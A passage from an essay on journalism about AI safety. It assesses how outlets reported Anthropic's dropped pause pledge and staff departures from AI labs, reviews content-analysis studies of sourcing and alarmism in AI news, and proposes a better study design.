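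Their wording varied a good deal, as the table shows. The Wall Street Journal's headline is given as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi, who thought it left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". The other headlines and phrases come from Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), Semafor, PC Gamer, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026).

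| Wording | Source | Does it match the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dropped its pledge to pause" | Semafor | Yes |
| "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments" | The Wall Street Journal | Yes, but it does not say which ones |
| "Narrows" its pledge | Shapero | True of the whole policy, too mild for the pause |
| "Ditches its defining safety promise" | PC Gamer | Yes on the removal; "defining" is an opinion |
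| "Drops binding AI safety pledge" | Tech Newsday | "Drops" is right, "binding" is misleading |
| "Broken" its commitments | Outsiders whose view thezvi reported | Not from the text alone |

Tech Newsday's word "binding" is misleading because Anthropic called the policy a "voluntary framework" and could rewrite it. A voluntary commitment can be binding, as a contract is, but another party can enforce a contract, and no outsider could enforce this policy. Tech Newsday was presumably contrasting a fixed rule with a flexible one, and "firm" would have conveyed that without implying a legal obligation.

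The new text deletes the condition in Anthropic's old promise, but that isn't enough to show that Anthropic broke the promise. It would have done so by continuing to train more powerful models after its safeguards had fallen behind. A reporter could have asked Anthropic whether any model it was training on the day before the change would have triggered a pause under the old rule. If the answer was yes, Anthropic avoided keeping the promise by withdrawing it.

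Some critics think the distinction is too generous. People rely on a conditional promise because they expect the company to keep it even when doing so is hard. If the company withdraws the promise as that time approaches, they are in the same position as if it had ignored the promise. Thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely saw it this way, and that some had concluded that every lab's safety commitments were worthless.

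A headline implying that Anthropic had abandoned its safety policy would also have gone too far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external review of those reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Later summaries gave less detail. In July 2026 the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades companies, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted the reviewers' phrase "moving the goalposts", which suits a promise that a company has changed. Readers cannot tell from the words "weakened or eliminated" which companies softened a rule and which deleted one. The same index ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, though a reader who knew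 only about the dropped pledge might have assumed that the company had fallen behind its rivals.

### Whether a promise should change with the evidence

Anthropic's general reply to the charge of retreat, given on the page where it publishes the policy, is that managing risk in a fast-changing field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests would detect a dangerous model or which safeguards would work, so a company that never revised its rules would sometimes be following bad ones. The original policy also committed Anthropic to regular updates, so anyone who relied on it had notice that the text would change, though not that the pause would disappear.

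The company's more specific argument for dropping the pause was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Shapero reported that Anthropic had hoped the industry would agree about the risks, but that this had not happened. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

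A discovery about which safeguards work is evidence about safety, whereas competition makes the promise harder to keep. Anthropic already had powerful competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Its hopes for a consensus may have been sincere, and their failure is a real change in circumstances. But that failure is not new evidence about how dangerous AI is, so a reporter should not summarise the revision as a response to such evidence.

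Critics answer that a commitment the company can revise at will gives outsiders little assurance. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member defended the new version by saying that the company should not tie itself to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, which worked because he could not untie himself.

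A hypothetical example shows how much a promise weakens when the company can rewrite it. Suppose a company with no policy would pause in 20% of the cases where its safeguards had fallen behind, and a company with a rule it could not change would pause in 90%. A third company has the same rule but rewrites it in seven out of ten such cases, and then behaves as if it had no policy. It would pause in 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of cases. Its promise raises the chance of a pause by 21 percentage points, compared with 70 for the unchangeable rule. The promise still helps, but much less than its wording suggests, so reporters covering the announcement should say who can change it.

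A company could leave itself room to respond to new evidence and still offer more assurance. It could give several months' notice before loosening a rule, require an outside body to approve the change, or promise to pause if its main competitors do the same. That last promise would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. A law would too, because competitors would have to obey the same rule. GovAI notes that company policies like this one have already become a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

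Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within 13 weeks of version 3.0 and published marked-up copies showing what each one changed. Its list of versions shows no marked-up copy for version 3.0, which removed the pause, so a reporter has to compare that text with the previous one. In both cases, the reporter can tell readers whether the company tightened, loosened or merely clarified a rule, without relying on a source inside the company or waiting for someone to resign.

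## What studies and a sample of articles show

The charges that the press favours predictions of doom or depends on companies are harder to check than a single promise, which a reporter can check by comparing two versions of a policy, because each charge describes a pattern across many stories. Researchers look for such patterns through *content analysis*, where they collect articles, answer the same questions about each one and count the answers.

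The studies described here cover AI news in general, much of it about products and business, and none looks separately at safety departures or broken lab promises. They can show how reporters usually cover AI, but not whether reporters covered the resignations of Jan Leike or Jacob Coxon the same way. A count of six stories about departures is more relevant to that question, but far too small to answer it.

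### Who speaks in AI news

Research on the charge that news coverage depends on companies goes back further. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets and concluded that it often amplified companies' self-interested claims. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

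Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a much higher share in The New York Times, where 67% of the people quoted in a sample of articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations supplied 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noticed that reporters called industry sources "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The Times had sued OpenAI days before this period began, so a newspaper can rely on industry sources without being on good terms with the industry. But the 67% figure would include any executives whom reporters quoted in order to challenge them.

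In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker analyzed 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations, business people 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. When journalists are excluded, business people supplied about 36%, the largest share but not a majority, and scientists 31%.

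*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most useful study for this subject because it counts former employees separately. Three graduate students coded 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, judging whether each dwelt more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. The table shows how their judgments varied with the people the articles cited. An article can appear in more than one row.

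| Who the article cited | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product under discussion | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Someone currently at a company | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| An expert or engineer outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| A former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| A politician or official | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| All articles | 208 | 37% | 46% |

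Three-quarters of the articles cited someone at a company, and about one in seven cited a former employee. The first row is the best evidence for the charge of dependence, since a quarter of all the articles cited only people with a stake in the product. Of those articles, most were favourable, but in a fifth the journalists supplied the criticism themselves.

Articles that cited former employees were much more critical, but that doesn't show that the former employees made them so, because a reporter already writing about a dispute will look for someone who has left. The group also has only 32 articles, so the true share that dwelt on costs could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 73%. The examples Vicsek and colleagues give concern Timnit Gebru, whose dispute with Google was about the ethics of existing systems, and the study period ended before the departures since 2023.

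The more recent *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the commercial media-monitoring firm Carma, measures attention in 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets across 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of companies and Anthropic 4%. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Dario Amodei 4%. These figures cannot show dependence, since much of the attention may be hostile, but they show that most newsrooms gave Anthropic little coverage in the year before Coxon made it a major subject.

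### How often AI news predicts disaster

Nirit Weiss-Blatt bases her charge of alarmism partly on studies from 2023. Her essay for Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early that year, which found that they were often sensational and tended towards warnings. She concludes that dystopian depictions "have far outweighed the utopian ones".

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He cited a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant, and a Canadian report that found few critical voices in the established press. Nielsen directed the Reuters Institute and co-wrote its 2018 study, so he was partly defending his own findings. He conceded that early work on British headlines about generative AI might be closer to Weiss-Blatt's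 view. Most of his evidence dates from before ChatGPT, while hers comes from the months after its release, when alarm was unusually high.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported harm from AI and sort the harms by type. Of the 16,312 articles it found, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and election lies, and 7.24% covered existential risk, which included extinction and loss of control. The existential risk articles made up about 2.8% of all the articles collected.

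This is strong evidence against the idea that doom dominates AI news, but it has gaps. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, largely because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers such as The Wall Street Journal, which had the first story on Coxon, are probably under-represented. GPT-4o's labels also differed from those of human coders so often that the researchers kept only six of their twelve categories. Existential risk was one of the six, which means the model found at least 70% of the cases that people had identified.

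Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), even though conservatives such as David Sacks have been among the loudest critics of doom coverage.

A second analysis shows that researchers, like reporters, can easily merge different worries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven broad risks. One of them, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles. In left-leaning outlets, articles in this category were mostly about weak products, such as a chatbot with easily broken guardrails, while in right-leaning outlets they were about extinction. The 20% figure is therefore a very poor estimate of the share of stories about extinction.

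Coding methods can also change the result. Zai and colleagues ran an automated analysis on the same newspaper coverage that their human coders had read. The human coders found mostly favourable views of AI's effects on daily life and the economy, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The researchers attributed the difference to the software's poor handling of context. Critics who say that AI news is mostly negative or mostly positive should therefore state whether people or software coded the articles.

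*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news about AI in different parts of the world. North American stories stressed caution more than stories elsewhere, but much of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how negative North American news is in general, including articles not mainly about AI. If that is right, much of what critics call alarmism about AI is the ordinary tone of American journalism.

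Coverage elsewhere can be much more positive. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg hand-coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies, rating 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Their sample covered firms that use AI, so it left out most news about the laboratories that build it. They still urged reporters to test companies' promises in practice, which critics of the lab-promise stories also want.

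All these studies count articles, so one read by ten people counts as much as one read by a million. If only three in every 100 of a newspaper's stories were about extinction, those three could still be the ones most of its readers saw. The figures are therefore evidence against the claim that editors mostly commission stories about doom, but not against the claim that most of what people read is about doom. Hoes and Gilardi tested a separate question, how such headlines affect the people who read them.

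### Six reports on the 2026 departures

The sample has six reports on the departures of February and September 2026. CNN and Tech Brew covered the February exits. The other four reports are about Coxon: the Axios interview, Huamani's report for the Associated Press, Nolan's for Fortune, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. The sample is small and not random. It includes only reports whose full text was open to read, so it leaves out Barrett's for Scripps News, which showed only a headline and summary.

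The coding counts a paraphrase as a quotation, even at second hand. The company counts as quoted only if someone spoke for it about the departure. An independent expert is someone outside the AI companies who comments on the warning, and a sceptic is someone who disputes it. If a report covers several departures, one instance of each item is enough, except that length of service must appear for each person.

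| Does the report | Axios | Huamani | Nolan | The Philadelphia Inquirer | CNN | Tech Brew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quote the leaver? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| quote the company? | No | No reply | No | No reply | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| quote a current colleague? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| quote an independent expert? | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
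| quote a sceptic? | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| state the leaver's job? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| state the time spent at that employer? | Yes | No | No | No | Hitzig only | No | 1 |
| separate observations from forecasts? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| check a company claim? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

Some of these entries are close calls. Tech Brew is marked "yes" for the company only because it paraphrased Elon Musk's account of the xAI exits, and its "colleague" is an Anthropic researcher whom The New Yorker had quoted on whether "we should just stop". CNN quoted Geoffrey Hinton, but as an earlier example of someone who left. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Altman, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump, but none of them was responding to Coxon. Nolan cited a survey of researchers, which is outside evidence, but did not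 quote an outside expert.

The two checks of company claims were modest, since each compared one company statement with another. Nolan reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training after the summer's security incidents, then pointed out that OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Tech Brew compared the ban on helping to make chemical weapons in Anthropic's published principles for Claude with the company's finding that its latest model was more open to such misuse. A stricter coder might want evidence from outside the company and count neither.

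The line on length of service relates to The Daily Wire's complaint that The Wall Street Journal had mentioned Coxon's short time at Anthropic too late. Three of the four September reports here didn't mention it. They said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, which was true but gave readers no way of knowing that he had spent four months of that time at Anthropic. Axios gave the figure after interviewing him, and the others were working from his posts.

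None of the six sampled reports quoted an independent expert, but the sample is too small to establish how rare such quotes are. Even if 39% of all reports on departures quoted one, a random draw of six would include no such reports about one time in twenty. Manthorpe's report for Sky News on the February exits quoted a Cambridge ethicist, and adding it to the sample would have made the count one out of seven.

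### How both charges can be true

An article supports the charge of alarmism when it repeats a forecast of disaster without including anyone who disputes it or indicating which parts the speaker witnessed. It weakens the charge when it includes doubts, ordinary explanations or details that undercut the warning. An article supports the charge of dependence on companies when it leaves a company's account unchecked or uses it to explain events, and weakens the charge when its reporters test that account or publish without the company's help.

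The six reports contain evidence for and against the charge of alarmism. All of them presented the views of the person who left, and none quoted a sceptic. But CNN and Tech Brew told readers that high turnover is normal in the industry, and Nolan wrote that the concerns were not new. Axios printed Coxon's remarks that "the word doom is kind of silly" and that worry inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China could amount to "excessive paranoia". Including those remarks suggests that Axios was not trying only to frighten readers.

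Four of the six reports left company claims unchecked or included none to check. But four also ran without any company account of the departure, and in two of those the companies had not replied by publication. Reporters who depended on companies for their stories would have been unlikely to publish so readily without the company's account. The sample looks quite different in this respect from general AI news, where Vicsek and colleagues found a company voice in three out of four articles.

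The difference is smaller than it seems, because departing and current employees are industry voices too. Everyone the six reports quoted in support of Coxon's warning worked for, or had just left, the companies he was criticising. Barakat's complaint that reporters treat insiders as the experts therefore applies to stories hostile to the companies as well as to friendly ones.

Huamani's report shows how a single story can fit both charges. It quoted Coxon's prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and, a few paragraphs later, Anthropic's statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nobody in the story tested either claim, so readers could come away believing whichever one fit their existing fear of AI or trust in Anthropic. A reporter can write such a story without favoring doom or fearing the loss of access. A news agency reporter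 with a few hours and no replies has only public statements to work with, and both sides had made some.

A study of general AI coverage had similar findings. João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts, and presented AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães argued that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies. On that reading, a frightening article can also flatter the companies by suggesting that nobody can stop what they are building.

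Haste also affects coverage of promises. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that "what is missing is follow-up reporting", because newsrooms have moved on by the time anyone could know whether a product worked. No such follow-up on OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power appeared for almost eleven months.

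### A study that would settle more

A better study would start with a list of everyone who left a safety team at a fixed set of companies during a fixed period, say January 2023 to December 2026, whether or not they said anything in public. Researchers could build the list from staff pages, professional profiles and the affiliations on research papers, which also record people who left quietly. A list drawn from news stories would reproduce the selection effect by leaving out departures that got no coverage.

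For each person who left a safety team, researchers would record seniority, length of service, any stated reason and the next job. They would then search a news archive for coverage in the 30 days after the departure and list the people for whom they found none. This list would show which departures the press passed over, which a sample of published articles cannot do. Researchers would also need a comparison group of equally senior people who left other teams, because a famous scientist's exit makes news whatever its cause.

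The charge of alarmism could then be tested. If it is right, leavers who publicly predicted extinction should have received more coverage than leavers of similar seniority who publicly made a specific complaint about their employer, as Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson did. If the two groups received about the same amount, a preference for predictions of doom would not explain the coverage.

Testing the charges of dependence and face-value sourcing requires a measure that treats departing employees and companies alike. Two coders who do not know the hypothesis would independently mark every checkable claim in each article, note whether it came from the departing employee or the company, and record whether the reporter had compared it with a document or another witness. They would record forecasts separately, since nobody can check them in advance, and note whether the article gave the reasoning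 behind them or a competing view. The researchers would publish how often the two coders agreed, and a third person would settle disagreements.

Reporters might check former employees' claims much less often than companies' claims, which would support the critics who think reporters are too easy on former employees. They might check companies' claims much less often, which would support the critics of access journalism. They might also check both often, or hardly ever. The researchers would need about 60 checkable claims from each side to tell a checking rate of 10% from one of 30% with reasonable confidence. In practice they would need more, because claims in the same article tend to share a reporter and a deadline.

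Researchers would need a separate list of promises taken from the companies' published documents, with the wording and any due date. They would then check whether any outlet returned to each promise after that date, and whether it reported that the company had kept the promise, changed it or left its meaning unclear. The list should also include kept promises, since reporting only the failures would make every company look equally unreliable.

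Even this study would have limits. Exit agreements may prevent some departing employees from giving their reasons, so the researchers would have to record "none stated" without knowing whether the person had no complaints or was barred from voicing them. They could show that an outlet did not cover a departure, but they would have to ask its editors why.
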